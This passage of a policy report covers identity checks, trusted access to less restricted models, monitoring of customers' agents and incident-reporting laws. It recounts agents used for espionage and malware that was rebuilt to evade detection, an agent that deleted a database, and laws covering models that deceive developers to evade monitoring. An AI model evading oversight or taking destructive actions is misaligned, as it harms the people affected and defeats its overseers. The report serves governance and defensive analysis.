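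The expiry date would not have shortened this shutdown, which lasted 19 days. The appeal and the written finding would have mattered more, because Anthropic could have shown within days that weaker models produced the same results. Requiring ongoing harm seems too strict. It would probably have prevented the June order, since nobody has publicly identified any harm from the jailbreak, but it would also prevent officials from acting on solid evidence that a model was about to help somebody attack a power grid. A better threshold would be a serious and specific risk that other available models do not already pose, with a judge able to review the evidence within a few days, in private if necessary.

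## Identity checks and the proposals to require them

Anthropic began asking some users for passports in April 2026, two months before the US government ordered it to shut out foreigners. It asked in only a few situations, so in June it still could not sort its customers by nationality. A know-your-customer (KYC) duty would make identity checks compulsory. Such a duty requires a business to verify who a customer is, and sometimes why they want the product, before or while serving them. Banks have had this duty for decades, but no US law yet imposes it on companies that sell access to AI models.

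### What Anthropic and OpenAI ask for

According to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*, users may have to identify themselves when they access "certain capabilities", during routine integrity checks, or for other safety and legal reasons. Anthropic does not list the capabilities, as Forrester's *Anthropic's Claude Rolls Out End-User Identity Verification* also noted. An individual photographs a physical passport, driving licence or national identity card, and may have to take a live selfie. Someone applying on behalf of an organisation must also give its legal name, address and registration number.

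Persona, an identity-checking company, collects and holds the photographs. Anthropic decides how long Persona keeps them and can look at them when it needs to, for example to review an appeal, but it does not store copies or train models on them. A user who fails the check can try again and then contact Anthropic through a help form. A user whose account is banned can appeal to Anthropic's safeguards team.

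A year earlier, OpenAI launched Verified Organization, a check that gives API customers access to more advanced models (Biometric Update, *OpenAI to introduce IDV screening for organizations*, 2025). Each identity document can verify only one organisation. In *OpenAI Requires Identity Verification For Access To Its Latest Models*, Forrester expected that this would help OpenAI block malicious developers and tie each developer to a single client.

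OpenAI's *API Organization Verification* now distinguishes between identity checks, which resemble Anthropic's, and business checks, which can involve tax records and questions about intended use. Customers who fail keep the access they already had. But OpenAI gives no further details about a decision and says nobody can manually override the result. Some customers can retry or appeal, depending on the check.

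### Who can use Mythos 5.2?

Both companies ask for much more from customers who want a model with fewer safeguards, under schemes known as trusted access. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it reserved the model's most powerful hacking abilities for a small group of trusted testers, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Astra was the first model OpenAI thought could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

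Anthropic's equivalent is Mythos 5.2, the less restricted version of Fable 5.2. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* says that security teams and life scientists can apply through separate programmes. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out three levels of access for security work:

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted work | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, confirming flaws | Authorised attacks that test an organisation's security | Authorised attacks on systems such as power grids |
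| Who may apply | Individuals and organisations | Organisations | Organisations |
| Main evidence | Identity or business check, description of the work | Also the testing team's record, and background checks | Also authority to test such systems |
| Maximum users | No default limit | 75 | 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks | None |

An independent researcher with a paid subscription can apply for access to Mythos 5.2, but only at the lowest level. Anthropic and the US government jointly review every application for the highest level. Applicants can reapply seven days after a refusal.

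Proof of identity is not always enough. In an October version of the programme's rules, Anthropic says that it also considers whether a government could force an organisation to hand over its access, and that it is more cautious with organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers.

The biology schemes work similarly. According to Anthropic, Fable models blocked professional biology and drug development questions in August, while the company was working with the US government to set up access to Mythos for life scientists. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* asks for a verifiable identity, an institutional affiliation and a research purpose that fits the institution's mission. Approved institutions must report any suspected misuse of their access within 24 hours.

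These schemes also change who pays when something goes wrong. OpenAI's contract for its trusted-access cybersecurity scheme makes the customer responsible for everything done with its approved credentials. If the customer breaks the scheme's rules and a third party makes a claim, the customer must cover OpenAI's costs, and the usual limits on the customer's liability do not apply. PocketOS, by contrast, faced caps on what it could recover from its suppliers. OpenAI can also suspend the customer at its sole discretion, without a refund.

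### 24,000 fraudulent accounts

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) shows what customers could do before these checks existed. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, but it accuses three Chinese laboratories of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, which they could use to train their own models. Anthropic attributes over 13 million of these exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek.

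That is about 700 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could easily reach. The laboratories bought access through resellers. One reseller ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the laboratories' requests with those of unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned an account, another replaced it.

The evidence comes from Anthropic, which supports export controls on China and uses the episode to argue for them. Fortune (2026) reported a dispute over what counts as illicit copying and what is standard industry practice, since AI companies routinely train small models on the answers of larger ones. However that dispute is resolved, it was fairly easy to open thousands of accounts under false pretences if the account numbers are roughly right.

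Compulsory checks would have made this harder. If each account had needed a different person's passport, and renting someone's identity had cost $30, the 24,000 accounts would have cost $720,000, plus replacements for those that Anthropic banned. A large laboratory could afford that, though it would also have to find 24,000 willing people. A criminal who needs only one account would pay $30. Identity checks are therefore more effective against operations that need many accounts than against an attack that needs only one.

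Anthropic tightened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, the routes that people had most often exploited to set up fraudulent accounts. It also used technical data about requests to link some of the accounts to particular researchers at DeepSeek. Providers can therefore sometimes identify a customer without seeing a passport, but usually after the harm has occurred.

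### The cloud rule

The first American proposals for know-your-customer (KYC) rules in AI were about computing power. In 2023, policy researchers suggested that the US government require companies that rent out computing power to identify customers using enough of it to train the most advanced models, keep records, and report high-risk customers. The government would learn about dangerous projects early and could have a customer's access cut off at any time, which is impossible once the customer has bought the chips.

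In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a broader rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024). The rule, whose text appears in AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* (2024), would require American cloud companies to verify the identity of every foreign customer before opening an account, even for a free trial. The companies would collect names, addresses, payment details, telephone numbers and the IP addresses customers connect from. They would also identify anyone who owns at least a quarter of a customer or exercises substantial control over it, and keep the records for two years after the account closes or the customer last uses it. Their foreign resellers would have to run the same checks. A separate part of the rule covers reports on training large AI models.

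The rule defines foreigners more practically than the June order did. It treats anyone located in the United States as a US person, so a Canadian engineer working in Ohio would count as one. But a cloud company would still have to question its American customers to establish that they were US persons.

The rule probably would not cover ordinary access to a model. It applies to services, such as server rental, that let customers "deploy and run software that is not predefined". Someone who sends questions to Claude through an API is using Anthropic's software and cannot install their own. However, the rule might cover a service that uses the same model as an agent and gives each customer a small computer on which the agent writes and runs programs.

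The comment period closed on 29 April 2024, according to Akin Gump's *Industry Files Comments to Proposed Rule on Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities* (2024), and Commerce does not seem to have issued a final rule. AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, lists the rule as proposed and not enacted. In January 2025, President Trump revoked part of its legal basis, Biden's executive order on AI. The identity checks rest mainly on an older order, which Trump signed in January 2021, so Commerce could still revive them.

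The main federal proposals of 2026 focus on models and their developers, not customers. One is the Senate's draft duty of care, which Stan describes. PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026) covers a bill that would make developers report their models' dangerous capabilities. Neither proposal is known to contain a general duty to identify customers. For now, providers mostly set their own rules on who must show a passport to use a model.

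### From a few training runs to millions of accounts

Legislators could not apply the cloud rule's approach to model access without changing it. Few customers rent thousands of chips for weeks or months to train an advanced model, and each spends millions of dollars, so a cloud company can afford to have an employee investigate every one.

A rule that applied only to large customers would miss a small customer who used an agent for a harmful task, and such a task can require little spending. Mythos 5.2 costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, so an agent that read two million tokens and wrote 200,000 while looking for a way into a company's network would cost $24.

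Providers cannot check a person's identity at each request, because agents send requests when nobody is at the keyboard. They have to identify the customer once, then use an access key to link later requests to that customer. If somebody steals the key, the thief's requests appear to come from the verified customer. Anthropic is therefore withdrawing ordinary API keys from its security programme, with a deadline of 15 December 2026 for the lowest level.

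Checking everyone would also produce many mistakes. Suppose a provider has ten million customers, including 1,000 criminals, and a check stops 80% of criminals but wrongly rejects 1% of honest people. Checking every customer would stop 800 criminals and wrongly reject about 100,000 honest people. If the provider instead checked only the 100,000 customers who ask for reduced safeguards, a group that includes 500 of the criminals, it would stop 400 criminals and wrongly reject about 1,000 honest people.

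| | Check everyone | Check only those who want reduced safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Customers checked | 10,000,000 | 100,000 |
| Criminals stopped | 800 | 400 |
| Honest customers rejected | 99,990 | 995 |
| Honest customers rejected for each criminal stopped | About 125 | About 2.5 |

Checking everyone stops twice as many criminals but rejects a hundred times as many honest customers. The 500 criminals whom the narrower check misses can use only the version with full safeguards. If those safeguards work reasonably well, there is a strong case for linking checks to what the customer can do with the model.

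### What banks' identity checks have achieved

Banks check customers to make it harder to launder money and finance terrorism. They verify the identity of anyone who opens an account, try to establish what activity is normal for that customer, and look more closely at risky customers. regalert.today's *Permitted Payment Stablecoin Issuer Customer Identification Program* (2026) describes a joint proposal by five American agencies to extend this approach to companies that issue stablecoins, digital tokens that usually track the dollar.

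Bank KYC has made it harder to hold money under a false name and has given investigators records to follow. It has been much less successful at stopping criminal money. The UN Office on Drugs and Crime estimated in 2011 that authorities seize less than 1% of the criminal money that passes through the financial system. Honest customers also have to prove who they are each time they open an account.

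The TD Bank case shows that identity checks achieve little if nobody monitors what customers do afterwards. The bank pleaded guilty to money laundering offences in the United States in 2024 and agreed to pay about $3 billion. It had names and documents for its customers, but for six years its automated systems did not monitor 92% of its transactions by value. One group moved more than $470 million through the bank and bribed employees with gift cards.

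Criminals can also get around identity checks by hiding behind a company that exists only on paper. Congress passed a law in 2021 that required most small companies to tell the Treasury who owned them. In March 2025 the Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States, according to regalert.today's *Beneficial Ownership Information Reporting Requirement Revision and Deadline Extension* (2025). American Action Forum's *Week in Regulation* reports that this removed 99.8% of the rule's compliance burden and that a later final version changed little. A provider that checks an American company's registration number can therefore confirm that the company exists without learning who controls it. Unless a KYC duty for AI made customers name their owners, as the cloud rule would have done for foreign customers, a front company could pass the check easily.

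### A duty that rises with the risk

A sensible KYC law for model access would leave most people alone and ask more of customers as the possible harm increases. The spending threshold in this sketch is only illustrative:

| What the customer wants | Whom the provider verifies | What the provider records |
|---|---|---|
| An ordinary model with full safeguards | Nobody | Contact and payment details |
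| More than $10,000 of use a month | The person or company that holds the account, and the company's owners | Names, registration number and the result of the check |
| Reduced safeguards for hacking or biology | The organisation and each person with access | Also the purpose and the systems or research involved |
| Reduced safeguards for work on critical infrastructure | The same people, with an outside reviewer | Also written permission from whoever runs the infrastructure |

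The spending threshold is meant to catch large-scale copying and mass fraud, not dangerous single tasks. It would have to apply to the combined spending of connected accounts, because otherwise a laboratory could spread its requests over thousands of accounts, each far below the threshold. Anthropic noticed shared payment methods and identical timing among DeepSeek's accounts. Signs like these should lead a provider to count the accounts together.

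The capability levels would need regular revision because next year's ordinary models will have abilities that are restricted today. An independent body should probably decide the levels, because providers could otherwise label a model safe to avoid checks, or dangerous to keep competitors' staff from using it.

Identity checks are harder to apply to builders' customers, because a thousand firms may use a model through one access key. Anthropic handles this in its security programme by considering how much control a builder's customers have. A security firm may apply to use Mythos for clients if its own staff run the model and check the results. A builder may also apply to sell a defensive product if customers cannot instruct it freely or see its raw output. Anthropic does not yet accept applications for products that let customers write their own prompts. OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber*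 was stricter in mid-2026 and did not let approved customers pass on their access at all.

For ordinary models, a lighter arrangement would be enough. The builder would keep its customers' names and attach a random customer number to each request, so the provider would see only the number. If one customer used the builder's product to commit fraud, the provider could have that customer blocked instead of cutting off the whole builder. A victim with a court order could get the number from the provider and then the name from the builder.

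This would mainly help victims who cannot tell whose agent harmed them, unlike the woman who lost her job over the wholesaler's email. An investigator could start with two years of records.

### A verified customer can still have a dangerous agent

Identity checks would have prevented very little of the harm in the cases so far. PocketOS was an honest company that used its own accounts, and its agent deleted the database anyway. The wholesaler would have passed any check too. OpenAI was its own customer when its agents attacked Hugging Face. In each case, the companies knew who was using the agent but did not expect what it would do.

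Asking for a purpose does not solve this. A stated purpose covers what the customer intends, and an agent can depart from it while carrying out an honest instruction. PocketOS would have truthfully written "software maintenance" on a form. Anthropic's middle level of access ties approval somewhat more closely to the agent's actions, because some teams must confirm that a person with authority over the target systems approves each test in advance. Even then, the agent could move from the approved network into a neighbouring one. Anthropic therefore also requires most participants to let it keep their data so that it can monitor what they do.

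Identity checks are more useful after an accident or a crime, when they give the victim somebody to sue. They can also deter people who know that a provider could name them. But identifying somebody to sue helps the victim only to the extent that the person can pay. The property manager with $50,000 would still be unable to pay for the flood, even if the provider had checked the manager's identity.

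Knowing more about customers could also make a provider easier to sue. On Ferguson's approach in the Rytr case, much depends on what a provider has reason to know about a customer's plans. A provider that collects a statement of purpose and ignores obvious contradictions in it has much more reason to know about those plans than one that never asks. Some companies may therefore prefer to ask less, which is an argument for making the questions compulsory. *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions on Violative Cyber Content*, a security practitioner's blog post, raises the possibility of the opposite motive, that Anthropic copied banks' procedures partly to avoid liability for damage. Both effects are possible, because a careful check would be evidence of reasonable care, while a careless one could count against the company.

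### Privacy and anonymity

Many people tell an AI model things about their health, marriage or employer that they would not tell a bank, and an identity check links those conversations to a passport. TechRadar found some Claude users worried that the company would keep their data and use it for other purposes. The i2Coalition (2024), a trade group for internet infrastructure companies, made a similar complaint about the cloud rule. It had "grave concerns" about the rule's effect on national security and on people who value the privacy of sensitive personal and commercial information. A large store of passports and internet addresses would be an attractive target for the hackers the rule was meant to stop.

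Providers can reduce the danger by collecting less data. For age checks, Anthropic uses a company called Yoti, which deletes the selfie or document as soon as it has checked the user's age and tells Anthropic only whether the user passed. That design works for age because nobody needs the person's name later. Under a KYC duty, someone must keep the name if victims are to trace an attacker, so Yoti's system could not simply replace Persona's. But the verifying company could delete the photographs and keep only an encrypted name and document number, which a court could request. Different companies would then hold the conversations and the identities.

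Some people need full anonymity, such as a journalist's source or a dissident whose government might demand the records. Splitting the data does not protect them well, because a court or a government can order both companies to hand it over. The only good answer is to leave ordinary models free of identity checks, and even then a payment card usually reveals a name. (Models that people can download and run themselves offer more privacy, and nobody can check their users at all.)

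### People without the right papers

About 850 million people have no official proof of identity, according to the World Bank. Others have documents that the providers won't accept. Anthropic and OpenAI reject digital identity cards, photocopies and temporary paper documents, and OpenAI accepts documents only from countries on its list. An applicant may also need a phone with a camera. Even people with acceptable documents can fail the check. A customer paying $200 wrote in *"Organization could not be verified"*, a post on OpenAI's forum, that they had tried a passport, a driving licence and a national identity card without success, apparently because the verification link kept expiring.

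The harm to people who fail an identity check is modest as long as they can keep using ordinary models, as OpenAI's policy allows. It becomes serious if providers gradually require the check for models that people need for work. A law could prevent some of this harm by requiring providers to accept an alternative to photo ID, such as confirmation from an employer or university, or an in-person appointment.

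Access requirements can also exclude small companies. To apply for Red Team Access, a security firm without any of Anthropic's preferred accreditations must have been registered for a year, employ two testers with recognised certificates, and provide a recent client reference, a work contract or a test report. A skilled team that started six months ago cannot meet these conditions, while its established competitors already have the better model. Anthropic can at least offer such a team the lower level of access while the firm builds a record.

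### Rented identities

A determined criminal can steal an identity or pay somebody to pass the check and hand over the account. Providers have begun to make this harder. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reports that, since September 2026, OpenAI has required individual members of its cybersecurity scheme to log in with a passkey stored on a physical device. A thief who obtains only a password can no longer use the account. The passkey gives much less protection against someone who rents out their identity, because they can post the device to the buyer.

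If a provider lets each person verify only one account, a criminal needs another accomplice for each additional account. A provider can also ask for a new selfie when an account's activity suddenly changes. These measures will not keep out a foreign intelligence service, which can recruit real employees at a real company. Identity checks are still worth having for the most dangerous abilities, because most criminals have fewer resources than an intelligence service. But a provider should not weaken a model's other safeguards on the assumption that every verified customer is honest.

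### Refusals without reasons

A provider that controls access to a leading model has considerable power over people who depend on it. In *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a security researcher at a large company writes that Persona confirmed their identity, but OpenAI refused them access and its support staff could not escalate the case. Anthropic had accepted the same person into its own programme immediately. This is one person's account, and OpenAI may have had a good reason that it did not share, but the researcher had no way to find out.

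Companies can normally choose their customers, and a provider has to be able to remove an attacker quickly. Explaining every refusal could also teach criminals what to change. These reasons justify acting first and withholding some details, but they don't justify refusing to review a case. Telling an applicant that a registration number did not match helps an honest business much more than it helps a thief. If the provider suspects a crime, an independent reviewer could see the evidence without sharing it with the applicant.

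The case for an appeal is stronger if the law requires the checks. A company penalized for admitting the wrong customers, but not for rejecting the right ones, will reject too many. Providers might also share lists of banned customers, so that one company's mistake would lead all the others to reject the same person. The cloud rule at least required companies to have procedures for helping customers whose identity they could not verify. A duty for AI providers should go further and give rejected customers a general reason and a human review with a deadline. Two weeks would be reasonable for an ordinary account, but a company whose product has stopped working because of a mistaken ban would need an answer within a day or two.

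## Monitoring what customers' agents do, and duties to report it

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed suspicious activity in Claude Code, its programming agent. The users turned out to be running a spying campaign against about thirty organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), published that November, attributes the campaign with high confidence to a group backed by the Chinese state.

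Claude did 80% to 90% of the work. People chose the targets and stepped in for perhaps four to six important decisions in each attack. At the busiest point, Claude made thousands of requests, often several a second. It also made mistakes, such as inventing passwords and presenting public information as secret. The attackers broke into a few of the targets.

Anthropic took ten days to work out the extent of the campaign. It banned accounts as it found them, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities. Its announcement does not give a start date for the attacks, so it is unclear how long they had gone on before the company noticed. Monitoring exposed the campaign, but too late to prevent every break-in. Identity checks might not have kept a state-backed group out.

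### The cases of 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers misuse that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. It describes criminals and lone individuals using the methods that the state-backed group had used a year earlier. Another group, probably working for Russia, targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and Europe. Its agents checked whether security products could detect its malware and, if so, rebuilt it.

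Agents can do this damage faster than a person can review an account. In one case, suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, an extortion group, went from a single stolen developer credential to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. A provider that reviewed suspicious accounts once a day would probably have been too late to stop them.

The same criminals used a stolen access key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Checking the identity of the key's owner cannot reveal this kind of theft, so the provider has to notice a change in how the account is used. Suspending the account would stop the thieves but also cut off the owner's agents.

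Anthropic found no hacking with its Fable or Mythos models, and says the safeguards on these models greatly reduce their ability to help with hacking. These models had also been available for much less time than the older ones. A provider can report only the misuse it finds, so readers cannot tell from such reports how much it missed.

### From a flag to a ban

Suppose a customer's agent starts mapping a hospital's computer network. A provider that monitors its customers would typically respond in five steps:

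1. A classifier reads the request and the reply and looks for signs of misuse. It can block the request immediately or flag it for later. Mapping a network is ordinary work for the hospital's own technicians, so one flag proves little.
2. Other software looks at the whole account. It might find that the agent mapped a bank and a ministry the day before, or that the customer shares a payment card with a banned account.
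3. An investigator reads the flagged exchanges, looks for connected accounts and considers innocent explanations, such as a contract to test the hospital's security.
4. The provider slows the account down, suspends it or closes it.
5. The provider warns the hospital, and may give evidence to the police or to other providers.

Anthropic used automated safeguards and human investigators to find 832 accounts that it banned for hacking-related violations between March 2025 and March 2026. It concluded that the most dangerous attackers now stand out less by their technical skill than by how they coordinate their agents. That makes human investigation more important, because coordination is hard to see in a single request.

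Only the first step is fast enough to stop an agent in the middle of a task. Even that would probably not have saved PocketOS, because a classifier designed to detect criminals is unlikely to flag an honest company maintaining its own software.

### How long providers keep the text

Investigators need stored text. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), a study of ways to govern AI models in use, lists the retention periods OpenAI and Google published as of 22 May 2026. The table adds Anthropic's policy from 2025.

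| Service | Usual period | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's API | 30 days | OpenAI can agree to leave a customer's content out of its monitoring logs, or to store none of it |
| Google's Vertex AI | 90 days | 60 days for designated models, including Claude Mythos and Claude Fable |
| Anthropic's API (2025) | Up to 30 days | Up to two years for text flagged as breaking the usage policy; some businesses could arrange for no storage |

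If the hospital discovered the break-in after 45 days, OpenAI's ordinary logs would probably be gone, unless somebody at OpenAI had already noticed the account and saved them.

When a provider does not store a customer's text, a classifier can still check each request, but investigators cannot later read what an agent did. They have only records such as bills, which show when the account was active and how many tokens it used.

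For this reason, companies have begun to limit these exceptions for more dangerous uses, as Anthropic does in its security programme and AWS does for certain models. This seems a reasonable compromise, because it lets a law firm summarise contracts in private without giving a hacker the same protection.

### Ansari's twenty controls

Ansari's study lists twenty ways to control a model when somebody sends it a request. Six monitor what happens, seven help to verify the records or the model, and seven restrict what users and agents can do. Ansari rated how ready each one is on a four-point scale, using documents from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and AWS, and chose the more cautious rating when the evidence conflicted. A second person independently rated seven of the controls, agreeing with Ansari on five and differing by one point on the other two.

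Fifteen of the twenty build on commercial systems already in use. These fifteen include request tracing, output filters, limits on how fast a customer can send requests, and the power to suspend an account. Two more could be ready in two or three years, and two need perhaps five to ten years of research. The last, using the energy consumed by each request as a warning sign, is speculative.

A regulator could therefore require many of these tools soon. But Ansari's readiness rating shows only that companies sell or use the technology, so the study separately asks how well each control would work against different opponents:

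| Who is misusing the model | Controls rated adequate, out of 20 |
|---|---|
| A user with few resources | 13 |
| A user with moderate resources | 6 |
| A user with a state's resources | 3 |
| A state running the model on its own computers | 0 |

In the last case, 17 of the controls are inadequate and three work partially. Most of the controls rely on an honest company running the model, because that company can count requests, filter replies and close accounts. Filters also work less well if somebody has retrained the model to get around them.

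The Chinese group that used Claude Code belongs in the third row, but Anthropic still caught it. These ratings are judgements based largely on documents and published research. A better test would be to hire security experts to open accounts, attempt realistic misuse and count how often the provider noticed.

### 95 attackers among 10,000 alarms

Even an accurate monitoring system produces mostly false alarms if attackers are rare. Suppose a provider has a million accounts and one in 10,000 is malicious, so there are 100 malicious accounts. Its system flags 95% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the honest ones. It therefore catches 95 attackers but also flags 9,999 honest customers. The share of alarms that are real is:

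95 ÷ (95 + 9,999) = 0.94%

If the provider suspended every flagged account, it would cut off about 105 honest customers for each attacker. Having staff spend 15 minutes checking each flagged account instead would take about 2,500 hours, more than a year's work for one person.

A second automated check of only the flagged accounts makes the problem much smaller. Suppose it keeps the flag on 90% of the malicious accounts and removes it from 99% of the honest ones.

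| | Malicious accounts flagged | Honest accounts flagged | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the first stage | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| After the second stage | About 86 | About 100 | About 46% |

An investigator could now spend an hour on each account and finish in less than five weeks, but the provider would miss about 14 attackers instead of five.

The second stage helps this much only if it uses different evidence from the first. If the first classifier flags honest security testers because their requests look like attacks, another classifier reading the same text will probably flag them again. The account's history or a client's written permission for the test would be more useful. This is one way identity checks and monitoring can support each other.

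The 1% error rate also has to apply to accounts, not requests. If a classifier wrongly flagged 1% of requests at random, almost every honest customer whose agent sent 1,000 requests a day would be flagged at least once a day. To flag only 1% of these customers each day, the classifier could wrongly flag only about one request in 100,000.

Providers can reduce the harm from false alarms by matching the response to the evidence. Blocking one request after the first stage is a minor nuisance for most honest customers. Suspending an account can halt a customer's whole business, so it should normally wait for the second stage and a person's decision. An attack in progress may justify an earlier temporary suspension, provided somebody reviews it within hours.

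### What companies must report

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, applies to companies that train the largest models. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) gives the text of the law, which requires a developer to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

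Four kinds of event count as critical safety incidents:

- Somebody gains access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this results in injury or death.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes injury or death.
- A catastrophic risk leads to actual harm. The law defines such a risk as one of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident.
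- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Tests designed to provoke this behaviour do not count.

The spying campaign probably would not have qualified, since nobody has reported injuries or damage on that scale. The harm from PocketOS's lost weekend was far too small to qualify.

New York and Illinois have passed similar laws that both take effect on 1 January 2027. New York's governor signed the final version of the state's RAISE Act in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). METR (2026) finds it very similar to California's law, except that it requires more detailed safety plans and faster reporting. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, the governor of Illinois signed that state's law in July, making it the first state to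 require independent safety audits.

On 25 June 2026, Representative Nathaniel Moran introduced a bill in Congress that covers many more kinds of event. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), the Commerce Department would decide which developers and models the bill applied to. A developer would have to report attempts by a model to evade human oversight or gain unauthorised access, and capabilities that could seriously help hackers or weapon makers. It would also have to report some near misses, where only luck or somebody outside the company prevented serious harm. The maximum fine would be $2 million, and each day of a continuing violation would count as a separate violation.

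| Law or bill | Deadline | When the deadline starts | Would it cover the spying campaign? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | 15 days | The developer discovers the incident | Probably not |
| New York | 72 hours | The developer determines that an incident happened, or has facts that support a reasonable belief | Probably not |
| Illinois | 72 hours | The developer has facts that support a reasonable belief | Probably not |
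| Moran's bill | 7 days | The developer knows or reasonably believes that something reportable happened | Possibly, as evidence of a hacking capability |

The New York details come from Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), and the Illinois details come from the engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. Moran's bill went to the House Committee on Energy and Commerce, according to LegiScan's *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026).

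Another proposal, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would count any loss of control or unauthorised access to a model's weights as a critical safety incident, even if nobody was hurt. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, says developers would have 72 hours to report an incident. The Act would cover events like the attack on Hugging Face better than the state laws do, but a customer deliberately using a model for spying would not count as the developer losing control of it.

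Reports under these rules go to governments. California keeps them out of public records and will publish only anonymised summaries. Neither its law nor Moran's bill requires a provider to warn organisations attacked by a customer. Anthropic warned the affected organisations in 2025, but a less careful provider could report to California on time without telling the victims. A short warning to each identifiable victim would often be more useful than the report to the state, because the victim can change passwords and close the route the attacker used.

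The duties to report also fall on developers, although a cloud host or a builder may hold the relevant records. If a criminal uses a model through a host that shares no records with the developer, the developer may never learn of anything to report.

### A duty to report without a duty to look

A company cannot report an incident it has not discovered, so if a law punishes late reports but not poor monitoring, a company can reduce its paperwork by monitoring less. Starting the deadline when the company has a "reasonable belief" that an incident occurred helps a little, because the company can't wait until it is certain. But it still needs to have seen some facts to form that belief.

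SB 53 creates a limited duty to look for critical safety incidents. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a safety framework that describes how they identify these incidents, and must then follow it, but each company decides how hard to look. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) describe this approach in *Trust but Verify* as trusting companies to design their own practices while giving governments the power to check them. They add that California still has to ensure that it receives enough information about serious incidents.

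American banks must run a programme capable of detecting certain transactions that may involve crime, and must file a suspicious activity report when they detect one. TD Bank's failure to monitor most of its transactions was therefore an offence in itself. The law also protects banks from customer lawsuits over these reports and forbids banks to tell customers about them.

American law requires online services to report child sexual abuse images that they know about, but expressly does not require them to search for any. One reason for caution about requiring searches is constitutional. If the government forces a company to search private messages, a court may treat the company as acting for the police, who normally need a warrant.

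It is uncertain whether a court would treat a customer's instructions to an AI agent like bank records or like emails. In 1976 the Supreme Court held that bank customers have no constitutionally protected privacy in the bank's records of their accounts. In 2010 a federal appeals court held that people do have such protection for emails stored by their provider. Such instructions look much more like emails than like bank statements.

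Legislators could avoid some of this difficulty by requiring competent monitoring without requiring anyone to read particular customers' text. For example, the law could require a provider to let independent testers open accounts, attempt planned misuse and publish the share of attempts that the provider detected. A provider that detected misuse in only two of 50 test accounts would then struggle to show that its monitoring was competent, even if it had reported every incident it knew about.

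### Confidential business and surveillance

Companies give agents their contracts, source code and customer lists. Some of these companies compete with the provider, and they have good reason not to want its employees reading that material. The concern is realistic because, according to the base-rate calculation, staff might have to look into nearly 10,000 honest accounts if there is only one automated stage. A second stage would reduce that to about 100. Providers can also hide names and irrelevant passages from reviewers, record every time an employee opens a customer's text, and delete the text soon after clearing the account.

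A company that still objects could keep the logs itself and hand them over only if a court orders it to. That would work for an established hospital or bank, but not for an attacker, who would destroy the logs.

Surveillance is a more serious objection because it affects people who have no commercial secrets. Ansari writes that monitoring individual requests is legally closer to intercepting communications than to financial reporting, and that it is unresolved how much of this monitoring privacy laws such as the EU's allow. A government that received reports about hackers could later ask for reports about protesters. This is plausible, since Anthropic's own September report includes customers who tried to use Claude to identify and monitor dissidents.

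Providers should still monitor agents despite these risks, because without monitoring the hospital's patients could lose their privacy too. To limit the risks, the law should require providers to report only a short list of things, such as attacks on computer systems and help with weapons. Police should need a court order to get anything else.

### Too many reports

If a company faces a fine for missing an incident but nothing for an unnecessary report, it will report almost everything. In banking, a 2018 study by the Bank Policy Institute, which represents large American banks, found that 19 institutions had reviewed about 16 million alerts in a year and filed about 640,000 suspicious activity reports. At the typical bank, law enforcement followed up on about 4% of the reports. The institute was arguing for lighter rules, and a report that gets no follow-up can still help a later investigation.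 But officials who receive too many reports can miss the important ones.

The state laws are unlikely to have this problem because they require reports of so few events. Moran's bill is more likely to have it, since models try to get around restrictions fairly often and a developer might report each attempt. The bill does tell the Commerce Department to avoid unnecessary reporting, and PYMNTS reports that Commerce would set the thresholds in consultation with developers.

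There is a good case for including near misses anyway. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) notes that nuclear power, aviation and health care already use incident reporting, and argues that AI needs it because new abilities can appear after a model's release. A sensible compromise would require immediate reports of serious events and a monthly count of minor ones, with a few examples. Fines should be for persistent failures, not for one wrong judgement about a borderline case.

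### Can a provider be liable for what it saw?

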